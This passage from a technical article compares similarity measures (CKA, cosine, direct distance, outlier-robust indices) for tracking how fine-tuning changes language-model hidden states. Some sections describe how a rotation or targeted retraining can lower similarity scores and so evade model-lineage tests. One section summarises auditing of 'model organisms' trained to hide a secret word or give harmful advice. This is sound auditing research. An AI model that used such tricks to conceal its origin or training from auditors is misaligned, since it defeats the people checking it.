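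The re-test followed a preprocessing convention that divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, which weakens the method against a deliberate rotation. Reordering the coordinates still doesn't change the result, but rotating the space can. In the three-input example, a 45-degree rotation leaves ordinary CKA at 1 but lowers this version to 0.89. The effect can be much larger in a language model, where a few outlier coordinates carry much of the variance. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks those coordinates in the original checkpoint, but a rotation spreads their variance over every coordinate, so the division no longer removes it. A lineage test that has to withstand rotation should centre the states without rescaling each coordinate.

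A high cosine between two checkpoints' centred hidden states is still strong evidence of common descent, because separately trained models do not share coordinates. But a low cosine is not evidence against common descent, since anyone with access to the weights can produce one with a single rotation.

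## Fine-tuning that adds the same vector to every hidden state

CKA is also unaffected by adding the same vector to every hidden state, although this, unlike a rotation, usually changes the model's outputs. If fine-tuning changes each input's hidden state from xᵢ to yᵢ = xᵢ + b, the mean hidden state also moves by b. Centring therefore removes b, and CKA is exactly 1 however long b is. The direct distance is ‖b‖ for every input.

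In the three-input example, adding b = (3, 4) turns the states (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (5, 4), (2, 5) and (2, 3). Each state moves a distance of 5, which is at least 2.5 times its original length. The mean cosine between old and new states is only 0.06, but CKA is still 1.

Later layers can undo a rotation exactly, but in a transformer they usually cannot undo a shift. The next block begins by dividing each shifted state xᵢ + b by its length, which depends partly on the angle between xᵢ and b. The same shift therefore changes later hidden states differently for different inputs, so CKA can be exactly 1 at the layer where the shift is added and lower in the layers after it.

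### Splitting the squared distance

Fine-tuning rarely moves every state by exactly the same vector, but any change divides into a shared part and a remainder. Write dᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ for the movement of input i, m = ȳ − x̄ for the mean shift, and rᵢ = dᵢ − m for what is left. Then

‖dᵢ‖² = ‖m‖² + 2 m · rᵢ + ‖rᵢ‖²

Because m is the average of the dᵢ, the rᵢ sum to zero, and the middle term vanishes in the average over the probe set:

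(1/n) Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² = ‖m‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖²

Rearranging the definitions gives rᵢ = (yᵢ − ȳ) − (xᵢ − x̄), so the remainder is the change in the centred states. CKA uses nothing but the centred states, which means that only the remainder can affect it. (The split holds for squared distances, not for the mean Euclidean distance.)

| Change to the three states | Mean squared distance | Squared mean shift | Remainder | CKA |
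|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) added | 25.00 | 25.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Second coordinate tripled | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 0.60 |
| Second coordinate tripled, then (3, 4) added | 27.67 | 25.00 | 2.67 | 0.60 |
| Both coordinates doubled | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the mean shift accounts for 90 per cent of the squared distance, but CKA is only 0.60. The relations between inputs may therefore not be preserved even when most of the squared distance comes from a mean shift. In the last row, the rest of the squared distance is the same size, but CKA is 1 because that part comes only from a change of scale.

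The split also depends on the probe set. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that fine-tuning models for a word-guessing game typically moved their hidden states 3 to 5 times as far on prompts from the game as on neutral ones. If the states move by one vector on all the game prompts and by a shorter vector in the same direction on all the neutral ones, a probe set with equal numbers of each puts 20 to 31 per cent of the squared distance in the remainder.

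### How much of the change is a shift

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured this split on 18 language models, each adapted to 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. The main adaptation method was LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction ΔW to each weight matrix. On inputs from the task a model was adapted to, the mean shift accounted for 83 per cent of the mean squared distance with LoRA and 81 per cent with full fine-tuning.

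There is a simple reason for such high figures. If a weight matrix receives a vector z, and μ is the average of z over all inputs, the correction adds

ΔW z = ΔW μ + ΔW (z − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. Since μ is often the larger part of z, almost any change to the weights produces a sizeable shared shift. Even for a LoRA with random weights, the shifts of individual inputs had an average cosine of 0.84 with their mean, against 0.91 for a trained LoRA. A large shared shift is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything, but its direction is more informative. When Gröger and colleagues trained a single constant vector per layer on the same tasks, its cosine with the trained LoRA's shift averaged 0.64, compared with 0.06 for the random LoRA's.

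These constant vectors worked as well as LoRA, with a mean accuracy of 0.746 against LoRA's 0.745 and the original model's 0.620. At the first layer, the adapted states are the original ones plus a vector, so CKA between the two models is 1 because centring removes the vector. Someone who measured only CKA at that layer would miss the change that raised accuracy by nearly 13 percentage points.

The shift is often sufficient but not necessary. Replacing LoRA's corrections with their averages kept 85 per cent of the accuracy gain, but subtracting the averages still kept 61 per cent, and two other ways of removing them kept 75 and 84 per cent. The size of the shared part also does not predict its effect. When Gröger and colleagues trained full-size corrections on behaviours such as answering in a given persona, the shared part grew from 90 to 95 per cent of what the corrections added, but the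 proportion of the trained behaviour it could reproduce alone fell from 87 to 69 per cent.

### Reading the training data from the shift

A mean shift can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, even when measured on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a known peculiarity. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, six had learned to hide a secret word in a game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. The organisms came from seven base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters.

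The group ran each organism and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original's hidden state from the organism's and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions. Each average is a shift in the mean, which centring removes, so CKA computed at any one position would discard the vector they were studying. If a probe set pools the five positions, centring removes only the average of the five vectors, and the differences between them remain.

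The vectors were interpreted in two ways. The first method inserted a vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, then listed the tokens the model predicted. At the best position for each model, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. The list for the cat-loving model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The second method added the vector to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model included a "cozy cat coffee" in its answer.

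An AI agent built on GPT-5 then tried to work out the purpose of each organism's training, and a second model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had found the broad objective.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings of the shift | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Readings of the shift | 0 | 82% | 24% |
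| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To find out whether the shift affects performance, Minder and colleagues replaced each state's component along the shift with the original model's. This raised the prediction error on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested, and lowered it on ordinary text in two of them. They see the shift as a form of overfitting. Every training document concerns the same subject, so the model reduces its error by representing that subject all the time. The test does not quite isolate the constant part of the shift, because it also replaces variation between inputs along the same direction.

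Adding ordinary text to the 40,000 training documents weakened the traces substantially, even when there was only one tenth as much of it. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above grade 2, though some models also learned the false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning for chat left few traces or none. This is compatible with the 83 per cent Gröger and colleagues found, since they measured the shift on inputs from the task itself.

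Later work examines what the vector contains. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) multiplies it by a matrix of derivatives from the original model to estimate how adding it to a middle hidden state would change the final one. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned towards a different trait, using the mean shift over 50 neutral prompts. One direction common to all of them accounted for about half the length of each shift, and traits that were opposites in behaviour did not produce opposite shifts. Part of a mean shift therefore reflects fine-tuning in general rather than the specific trait. Researchers can subtract that part by comparing several models fine-tuned from the same base.

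A base model and its chat version also need to be compared on identically formatted text. Experimenters often give the chat model its template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and give the base model plain text. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) points out that the difference then includes the effect of the formatting. In three model families, the formatting multiplied the effective rank of the differences, roughly the number of directions they occupy, by 2.0 to 3.9. A constant vector would occupy only one direction, so the template can distort the remainder as well as the mean shift.

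### Movement along a chosen direction

The length of m gives no indication of what the change means. For that, an experimenter can measure m along a direction whose meaning is already known. A persona vector is such a direction for a character trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) sets out the usual recipe. The experimenter prompts one model for answers that express the trait and answers that do not, averages the hidden states over the tokens of each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. If v is the result, the movement of a fine-tuned checkpoint along it is

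m · v / ‖v‖

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues compared this kind of movement with how strongly the model expressed the trait after fine-tuning.

If fine-tuning adds b = (3, 4) to every hidden state, the states move 5 along a trait direction of (0.6, 0.8), −5 along (−0.6, −0.8) and 0 along (0.8, −0.6). The direct distance is 5 and CKA is 1 for all three trait directions, so neither measure distinguishes an increase in the trait from a decrease or an unrelated change.

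The calculation assumes that v has the same meaning in both checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this for four traits in the OLMo-3-7B family, where vectors taken from early pre-training checkpoints still steered the finished chat model towards the corresponding trait. The base model's refusal direction in the previous section did not transfer in this way, so it is safer to confirm that v steers both checkpoints before measuring movement along it.

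### Centroid distances

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the length of the mean shift under the name *centroid distance*. A centroid is the average hidden state over a set of prompts. The paper introduces a training penalty that discourages changes to each weight matrix within its 768 leading singular directions. It trains two Qwen models and one Llama model with this penalty and with several other methods, on about 25,000 mathematics examples.

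On Qwen2.5-3B, the penalised model's centroids stayed among the closest to the original model's. Dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each training token by the probability the model already assigns to it, moved the centroids farthest. The paper presents these results as two-dimensional projections, which can make a shift look smaller than it is but never larger.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* takes the small centroid shifts as evidence that the penalty preserves the geometry of the original hidden states. A centroid distance cannot establish this because it omits how each input's shift differs from the average shift. For example, if the inputs exchanged hidden states with one another, the centroid would not move and the distance would be 0.

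The size of the shift is also an uncertain guide to forgetting. On Qwen2.5-3B, dynamic fine-tuning produced the largest shifts but lost the least average accuracy outside mathematics. It lost 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 with the penalty and 6.2 with ordinary fine-tuning. The order changes when the score is the share of questions answered correctly at least once in four attempts, where dynamic fine-tuning lost 3.5 points and the penalised model gained 1.4.

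### States that move relative to one another

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used a direct distance and a relational measure to argue that fine-tuning in their experiment did more than add the same vector to every hidden state. They wanted to know why a model that learns new facts begins to get old ones wrong. They taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B the countries of 10,000 invented places. In one version, the place names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In another, they were random identifiers.

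Accuracy on real facts held out of training fell by 10.3 points with the name-like inventions and by 2.1 with the identifiers. Self-distillation reduced the drop with name-like inventions to about 3 points. It penalises the KL divergence between the model in training and a frozen copy from an early stage. KL divergence measures how much two models' output probabilities differ.

Kaplan and colleagues measured direct distance as one minus the cosine between each held-out name's hidden states before and after fine-tuning, at layer 14 of 28. The average distance rose to about 0.05 in the first epoch under all three conditions, as the model learned the question format. It then rose to about 0.11 with name-like inventions and standard fine-tuning, but stayed near 0.05 with identifiers or self-distillation.

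This drift alone does not show whether the names moved together. The second measure compares the angle between each pair of names before and after training:

neighbourhood change = average over pairs of |cos(yᵢ, yⱼ) − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)|

It reached about 0.07 under standard fine-tuning and 0.02 under self-distillation. If all the states had rotated together, the drift could have been large but the neighbourhood change would have been 0. Both rose, so the angles between names must have changed. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the held-out names were reorganising.

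The two measures together do rule out a common rotation, but not a common shift, because neither centres the states. In the three-input example, adding (3, 4) gives a neighbourhood change of 0.94 although CKA is 1. A shift could even produce values close to the reported ones. Suppose all states have length 1 and the shift is perpendicular to them, with length t. The cosine between an old state and its new version is then 1/√(1 + t²), and a pair of states with cosine c ends up with

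(c + t²) / (1 + t²)

A drift of 11 per cent corresponds to t² = 0.26. If pairs start with a cosine of 0.7, the neighbourhood change is 0.06 for that drift and 0.03 for a drift of 5 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.7 between invented name-like words and real cities at the last layer.

The paper's appendix also reports the average cosine between held-out real names and invented ones, which fell by about 0.09 under standard fine-tuning and barely changed under self-distillation. A perpendicular shift common to both groups would have raised it, so the real and invented names probably moved differently. The pattern of forgetting also supports interference between similar names, since forgetting grew as the invented names became more name-like, from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points over four levels of resemblance. These results don't settle whether the real names also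 rearranged among themselves. Computing CKA on the held-out names alone, or subtracting their average state before taking the cosines, would test that directly.

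## A classifier altered to produce chosen CKA scores

Centring removes a shift that all inputs share, but not one that affects only some of them. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving part of the probe set far enough can bring CKA close to 0, even when a classifier applied to the hidden states gives the same answers. They also retrained an image classifier so that the CKA scores between its layers formed almost any pattern they chose, including a Christmas tree. This lowered its accuracy by about half a percentage point.

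### Moving part of the probe set

Take a centred state matrix X. Leave a fraction ρ of the inputs where they are, and move all the others a distance c in one direction v. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered states approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖s‖²/A × √PR

Here s is the average state of the unmoved inputs, A is the average squared length of all the original states, and PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components.

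The first factor is 1 when half the inputs are unmoved and near 0 when few are. The second measures how far the average of the unmoved inputs already was from the overall average, and is close to 0 if the moved and unmoved inputs were thoroughly mixed. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the states occupy. It is 16 if the variance is spread evenly over 16 directions, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. With half the inputs unmoved, a second factor of 0.05 and a participation ratio of 16, the limit is 1 × 0.05 × √16 = 0.2.

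The proof is short. After centring, an unmoved input sits at x − (1 − ρ)cv and a moved one at x + ρcv. Let t be the list of n numbers with −(1 − ρ) for each unmoved input and ρ for each moved one. For large c the new Gram matrix is almost exactly c²tt', which records only the group each input belongs to. CKA therefore approaches the cosine between K and tt':

t'Kt / (‖t‖² ‖K‖) = ‖X't‖² / (‖t‖² ‖K‖)

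Because the centred states sum to zero, X't = −nρs. Substituting this together with ‖t‖² = nρ(1 − ρ) and ‖K‖ = nA/√PR gives the formula.

Neither c nor v appears in the limit, so the direction of the movement doesn't affect it, but the choice of which inputs to move does. In the three-input example, moving the first input, (2, 0), far away brings CKA to 0.95, because that input already lay opposite the other two. Moving the second, (−1, 1), far away brings it to 0.47.

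Swapping the moved and unmoved inputs leaves the formula's value unchanged, so the case of a single outlier is easy to work out. For one moved input of typical length, the limit is √PR/(n − 1), where PR is the participation ratio. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 16, that is 0.0004. But the outlier has to move far to lower CKA substantially, and the distance needed grows with the square root of n. In this example, halving CKA takes a move of about 66 times the typical length of a state.

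### Clusters, classes and single images

Davari and colleagues first tried this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a cube with sides 1 unit long in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from an identical cube centred 1.1 units away, then moved the second cube in a random direction. The distances within each cube stayed the same, but linear CKA between the original and altered data soon fell below 0.2. By the theorem, the limit for these data is about 0.11. The same algebra shows that CKA drops below 0.2 after a move of about 11 units, not much more than the 9 units between a typical point and the average point.

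CKA with an RBF kernel also fell below 0.2 when the bandwidth was the median distance between points. At a fifth of the median, the move did not change CKA, but this is not an advantage, because CKA would stay near 1 even after shuffling all the points. In 1,000 dimensions, almost every pair of points is about the median distance apart, where this narrow kernel has a value of exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, so each Gram matrix is almost the identity matrix. Davari and colleagues also warn that such a narrow kernel may capture only trivial relationships.

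They then tested a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A linear classifier fitted to the last hidden layer sorted 10,000 training images with about 91 per cent accuracy. They moved the representations of one whole class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered representations quickly fell to 0, although the same classifier still sorted both with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Moving a single image's representation also lowered CKA, but only over what they call a relatively high distance, as the square-root rule predicts.

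Such a movement does not change a network's output if the next layer's weight vectors are at right angles to v. In a transformer, however, normalisation would shrink the other components of a state that had moved far along v.

In all these cases, the direct distance is 0 for each unmoved input and c for each moved one, so it shows which inputs moved and how far. The table covers a layer with 10,000 inputs and variance spread evenly over 16 directions, with movement at right angles to the original states. Distances are in units of the typical state length, and the last column gives the scale-free Procrustes similarity.

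| Inputs moved | Distance each moved | Mean distance | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 66 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 5.00 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

CKA is almost the same in the last two rows, although fifty times as many inputs moved in one as in the other. Procrustes similarity falls less because it doesn't square the singular values. The single outlier barely changes the mean distance, so an experimenter should also sort the individual distances. These should be computed without centring the states first. When half the inputs move by 10, centring makes every input appear to have moved by 5, and the sorted distances no longer show which ones moved.

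### Retraining towards a chosen pattern

Researchers often display CKA as a map, a square grid with the score for every pair of layers in one network. Davari and colleagues trained an already trained CIFAR-10 network for 30 more epochs on the sum of two losses. One loss kept its outputs close to those of the original network, and the other penalised the difference between its CKA map and a target map. They adjusted the weight of the map loss at every step, lowering it whenever validation accuracy fell by more than a set tolerance.

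The original accuracy was 85.9 per cent. The table gives the accuracy after retraining towards three targets, using linear CKA or an RBF kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 times the median distance.

| Target | Linear | RBF, 0.2 | RBF, 0.4 | RBF, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 85.4% |
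| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 85.3% | 81.7% | 84.3% |

Retraining the network to produce CKA maps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword left its accuracy between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. On corrupted images, the networks retrained with linear CKA had average accuracies of 65.5 to 66.0 per cent, compared with 66.0 for the original. Raising CKA therefore never reduced accuracy by much, but lowering it sometimes did. Accuracy fell by up to 4.2 points with an RBF kernel, and from 88.7 to 85.2 per cent in a vision transformer, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as minimal.

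The training objective did not specify how the network should reach its target CKA scores. Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar, and found that many images from one class had moved away from the rest in a single direction, as in the theorem.

Moving a subset of inputs in only one of two state matrices usually lowers CKA, because only one Gram matrix approaches tt'. Moving the same subset far away in both brings CKA close to 1, whatever the other inputs' states are, because both Gram matrices approach tt'. Suppose one input in 100 is 10 typical lengths from the others in both checkpoints, and further training replaces everything else in every state with something unrelated. In the 16-direction layer, CKA is then 0.94, although Procrustes similarity is 0.50 and every input has a direct distance of about 1.4, as expected for unrelated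 states.

An engineer can also lower the score without singling out a subset. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong, irrelevant noise to every state reduces CKA to at most about √(k/n), where k is the number of directions the original states occupy and n is the number of inputs. With 16 directions and 10,000 inputs, this limit is about 0.04. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that representing exactly the same function does not guarantee two networks any minimum CKA, because the score also depends on how each network scales and duplicates its features.

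This matters for the lineage tests described earlier, in which Zhang and colleagues ruined a language model by training it to lower its CKA. Davari and colleagues kept their classifier working by also training it to reproduce its old outputs. They changed the scores between layers of one small image network, not between a language model and its source, so they haven't proved that the same method would work in a lineage test. But lineage tests should not be designed on the assumption that lowering CKA must damage the model.

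### Outliers that arise in training

The best-documented natural case is in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020), which reports CKA maps for image networks of many sizes. In the wide or deep networks, many consecutive layers had very high CKA with one another, which appeared as a bright square on the map. The paper calls this the block structure and traces it to one principal component that explained most of the variance and passed almost unchanged from layer to layer. When one component dominates both state matrices, CKA reduces to the squared cosine between the two dominant components.

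Two years later, the same researchers identified what the component represented by projecting each test image onto it in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022). Most projections were small, but a few were orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images shared a simple feature, such as a blue background. In a network with different random starting weights, the dominant images had white backgrounds instead. Plain blue images produced hidden states with even larger norms in the first network, as did plain white images in the second.

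Removing the most dominant 10 per cent of images from the probe set eliminated the block structure in all three training runs of a 164-layer network. In one run, removing 1 per cent was enough. Changing the kernel did not help. The linear kernel gave most weight to the similarity among dominant images, the cosine kernel split the images into two groups, and the RBF kernel made each dominant image dissimilar to everything, including the others. Removing the dominant images also eliminated these large differences between kernels.

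The dominant images also affected comparisons between checkpoints. In a 110-layer network trained for 300 epochs, the CKA map within each checkpoint hardly changed after epoch 20. But CKA between those checkpoints and the final network stayed low for much of the first half of training, while the set of dominant images kept changing. In the 164-layer network, Nguyen and colleagues followed one image that was dominant at the end. Its projection dropped sharply at epochs 0, 120 and 240, the same checkpoints that had very low CKA with the final network. This matching timing suggests that a few images account for much of the drop in CKA, and recomputing the curve without them would test this. From the CKA curve alone, a reader might conclude that the whole representation had been reorganised at epoch 240 and then restored.

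The network can perform well without these outliers. Penalising the dominant component during training removed the block structure and left accuracy the same or slightly higher. On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised one deep network's accuracy from 74.1 to 75.1 per cent.

Language models also produce outliers. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the first token's hidden state is typically close to ten times as long as those of other tokens. A probe set that pools every token of 100-token texts contains one such row in 100, roughly as in the second row of the earlier table. If training changed only the first token's length, CKA could fall to about 0.25. The paper describes such a change. In the models with normalisation, one attention head increased the first token's length from about 500 to 3,600, while in a model without normalisation it stayed between about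 300 and 500 in every layer. Leaving first tokens out of the probe set avoids the problem.

Davari and colleagues write that they do not intend to cast doubt on CKA or on recent work that uses it, and that many applications may never encounter some of the changes they constructed. Their warning is strongest for models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as pre-trained models downloaded from the internet. They advise using several measures, and name Procrustes distance as one that is easy to interpret. Using several measures can also support a CKA result. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) used other measures to retest an earlier CKA finding that image networks trained to withstand adversarial changes to their inputs have especially similar hidden states. The results matched, so the finding was probably not an artefact of CKA.

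### Measures built to resist outliers

Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) later tried to limit how much any one input can contribute. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* introduced manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), which replaces the full Gram matrix with a table of each input's nearest neighbours. A neighbour's weight falls with its distance, and a separate scale for each input gives every row the same total, so a distant outlier can't dominate the table.

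They repeated the experiment with two separated clusters. CKA fell as the clusters moved apart, while MKA settled at a higher, constant value. In another test, they placed 500 points on five concentric rings and merged the rings step by step. MKA correctly ranked the stages by how far they departed from the original, for every number of neighbours tried. A version of CKA restricted to near neighbours did so only when that number was small, and ordinary CKA failed. With MKA, the block structure also faded, and in later layers it disappeared.

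MKA's advantage was less consistent on trained networks. Islam and colleagues used a benchmark of six tests, one of which checks whether a measure can separate models trained on different amounts of mislabelled data. MKA had the best average rank on image networks and tied with other neighbour-based measures on graph networks. CKA was clearly the best measure on the language models BERT and ALBERT.

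Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, use only the order of distances, not their sizes. Their triplet similarity index (TSI) checks, for every set of three inputs, whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. The score is the share of comparisons with the same result in both checkpoints. It is 1 for identical states and about 0.5 for unrelated ones.

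A comparison among three unmoved inputs can't change, which gives TSI a guaranteed minimum. If 20 of 1,000 inputs move, the share of comparisons that involve none of them is

(980 × 979 × 978) / (1,000 × 999 × 998) = 0.94

When Soares and colleagues moved 2 per cent of the inputs farther and farther in random directions, TSI stayed close to this minimum, while CKA fell to near 0. CKNNA also fell to near 0, even though it is based on neighbours, because the version they tested chose neighbours by dot product. A very long state vector has large dot products with those of many other inputs, so it becomes a neighbour of them all. Choosing neighbours by Euclidean distance avoids this. The guarantee for TSI is useful only when few inputs move, because the minimum drops to about 0.125 if half of them do.

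They also compared checkpoints of a vision transformer with its final state. TSI rose steadily from about 0.5 to 1 over training, so it still tracked ordinary learning despite its resistance to outliers.

A measure that resists large movements by a few inputs can miss a change that matters. Soares and colleagues constructed three tight clusters and moved the third from near the first to near the second. CKNNA stayed at 1 because every input kept its nearest neighbours, and MKA misses such changes for the same reason. TSI detected the move but can miss others. With points at 0, 1, D and D + 2 on a line, where D is large, moving the last point to D + 1 leaves TSI at 1. CKA has the opposite weakness, staying close to 1 when two clusters are far apart and some inputs within one of them trade places. Direct distance detects all three changes and identifies the inputs involved.

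## Noisy fine-tuning and low-rank pre-training, measured both ways

Two studies from 2026 measured both direct distance and CKA on the same trained language models, and neither built in a change beforehand. The first compares models fine-tuned from one pre-trained checkpoint on either clean or corrupted data. The second compares networks trained from scratch, one with ordinary training and the others with memory-saving methods.

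### Clean and corrupted fine-tuning data

In April 2026, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reported experiments on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. The researchers fine-tuned each model on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with 10,000 to 20,000 training examples per task. They trained once on clean data and again after corrupting 20, 30 or 40 per cent of it with wrong labels, typing errors or grammatical errors. They ran the models trained on clean and noisy data on the same 1,000 clean test examples and compared them at every layer, using linear CKA and the cosine after centring. The paper does not specify which token's hidden state represents each example.

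Only wrong labels substantially reduced accuracy in sentiment classification. With 40 per cent of labels wrong, accuracy fell from 91.3 to 75.5 per cent in GPT-2, from 94.4 to 57.7 in Qwen2 and from 94.1 to 85.1 in Llama-2. Typing and grammatical errors changed it by less than half a percentage point.

The two measures gave largely similar results. Both were high in the early layers and generally lower in the later ones, where the models hold most of their information about the task. Wrong labels lowered both the most. The paper reports CKA values of 0.11 to 0.42 for noisy training, compared with at least 0.890 between clean models trained with different random seeds. It concludes that noise mainly alters the task-specific layers and that random variation between runs cannot explain the drop.

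The second conclusion needs another baseline, the CKA between two noisy runs. The paper compares only clean runs with each other, but noisy training varied far more between runs than clean training did. With 40 per cent wrong labels, three more Llama-2 runs ended at 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 per cent accuracy, so two noisy runs might have a low CKA with each other.

The researchers also separated the test examples whose predictions changed under noise from those whose predictions stayed the same. In the last layer of Qwen2's sentiment model at 40 per cent noise, CKA was 0.260 for the first group and 0.612 for the second. Hidden states had thus moved relative to one another even where the answers had not changed. (In Llama-2's question answering, CKA was slightly higher for the examples whose predictions changed.)

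CKA would miss one kind of damage that wrong labels could cause. Suppose a layer represents only sentiment, along a single direction, and noisy training makes the model swap positive and negative reviews. The swap is a reflection, which CKA ignores, so CKA is 1, while the centred cosine is −1 for every review.

### Low-rank and full-rank pre-training

Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, pre-trained Llama-style models of 60, 130 and 350 million parameters on web text. Ordinary, full-rank training can change a weight matrix in any direction, while low-rank methods save memory by restricting the weights or their updates to fewer directions. Of the five low-rank methods in the study, GaLore and Fira change the optimiser, CoLA and SLTrain build the weight matrices differently, and ReLoRA trains small additional matrices that it periodically merges into the weights.

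The group compared each low-rank model with the full-rank one at every layer, using all token positions in 1,000 held-out texts. They computed the mean Euclidean distance, the cosine without centring, and linear CKA, and ranked the methods by a total deviation. The table shows this ranking alongside perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better.

| Method | Perplexity at 350 million parameters | Deviation from the full-rank model, averaged over layers |
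|---|---|---|
| Full-rank | 19.43 | – |
| ReLoRA | 29.99 | smallest |
| GaLore | 19.87 | intermediate |
| SLTrain | 20.64 | intermediate |
| CoLA | 19.58 | one of the two largest |
| Fira | 17.40 | one of the two largest |

The model closest to full-rank training was the worst at predicting text, and one of the two farthest from it was the best. (The paper's abstract names GaLore as the closest method, but its results and conclusion name ReLoRA.)

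The two direct distances can give different results, as they did for Fira, whose hidden states were far from the full-rank model's in Euclidean distance but pointed in similar directions. When the cosine between two states is near 1, the distance between them is almost entirely a difference in length. Fira's states had probably grown longer, since the largest singular values of its weight matrices peaked at about 40, compared with roughly 4 to 7 for full-rank training. Its deviation fell sharply at the final layer, where normalisation removes differences in length.

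For CoLA, the cosine was near 0 in every layer, and Shivagunde and colleagues describe its representations as orthogonal to those of full-rank training. But CoLA puts a nonlinear step inside each weight layer, so its network cannot start from the full-rank network's weights. The two networks therefore share no coordinates, which is enough to explain a cosine near 0 and makes CKA the better measure for this pair.

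According to the main text, the measures also gave different results for where the models differed, with Euclidean distance growing in the later layers and CKA lowest in the middle ones. According to the appendix, however, all three measures diverged most in the later layers.

The paper concludes that low-rank methods are not interchangeable with full-rank training, even at similar perplexity. It ran each method only once, so it did not measure how far two full-rank runs would diverge. It also found that checkpoints with larger Euclidean distances from the full-rank model and lower CKA with it tended to score higher on eleven language tasks. The rank correlations were 0.55 to 0.66 for distance and −0.42 to −0.78 for CKA. Training time may explain this, because models move farther from the full-rank one and improve as training goes on.

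### A small direct distance guarantees a high CKA

Where two checkpoints' states are close enough together, CKA has to be high. Let X and Y be the centred state matrices, let E = Y − X be the change, and let σ₁ be the largest singular value of X. Define the centred relative distance ε and the stable rank r as

ε = ‖E‖ / ‖X‖
r = ‖X‖² / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and k if it is spread evenly over k directions.

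1. Substituting Y = X + E into the Gram matrix L = YY' gives L − K = XE' + EX' + EE'.
2. Multiplying a matrix by X increases its Frobenius norm by a factor of at most σ₁. The first two terms therefore have norms of at most σ₁ε‖X‖ each, and the third has a norm of at most ε²‖X‖².
3. The largest eigenvalue of K is σ₁², so ‖K‖ is at least σ₁². Dividing by ‖K‖ gives

‖L − K‖ / ‖K‖ ≤ 2ε√r + ε²r = δ

4. CKA is the cosine of the angle between K and L, treated as two long vectors. L lies within a ball of radius δ‖K‖ around K. If δ is below 1, the widest possible angle belongs to a line from the origin that just touches the ball, and its sine is δ. Hence

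CKA ≥ √(1 − δ²)

With ε = 0.05 and r = 4, δ is 0.21 and CKA is at least 0.977. The table gives the guaranteed minimum, rounded down, for other values.

| Centred relative distance | r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| 0.05 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.897 |
| 0.10 | 0.977 | 0.897 | 0.280 |
| 0.20 | 0.897 | 0.280 | none |

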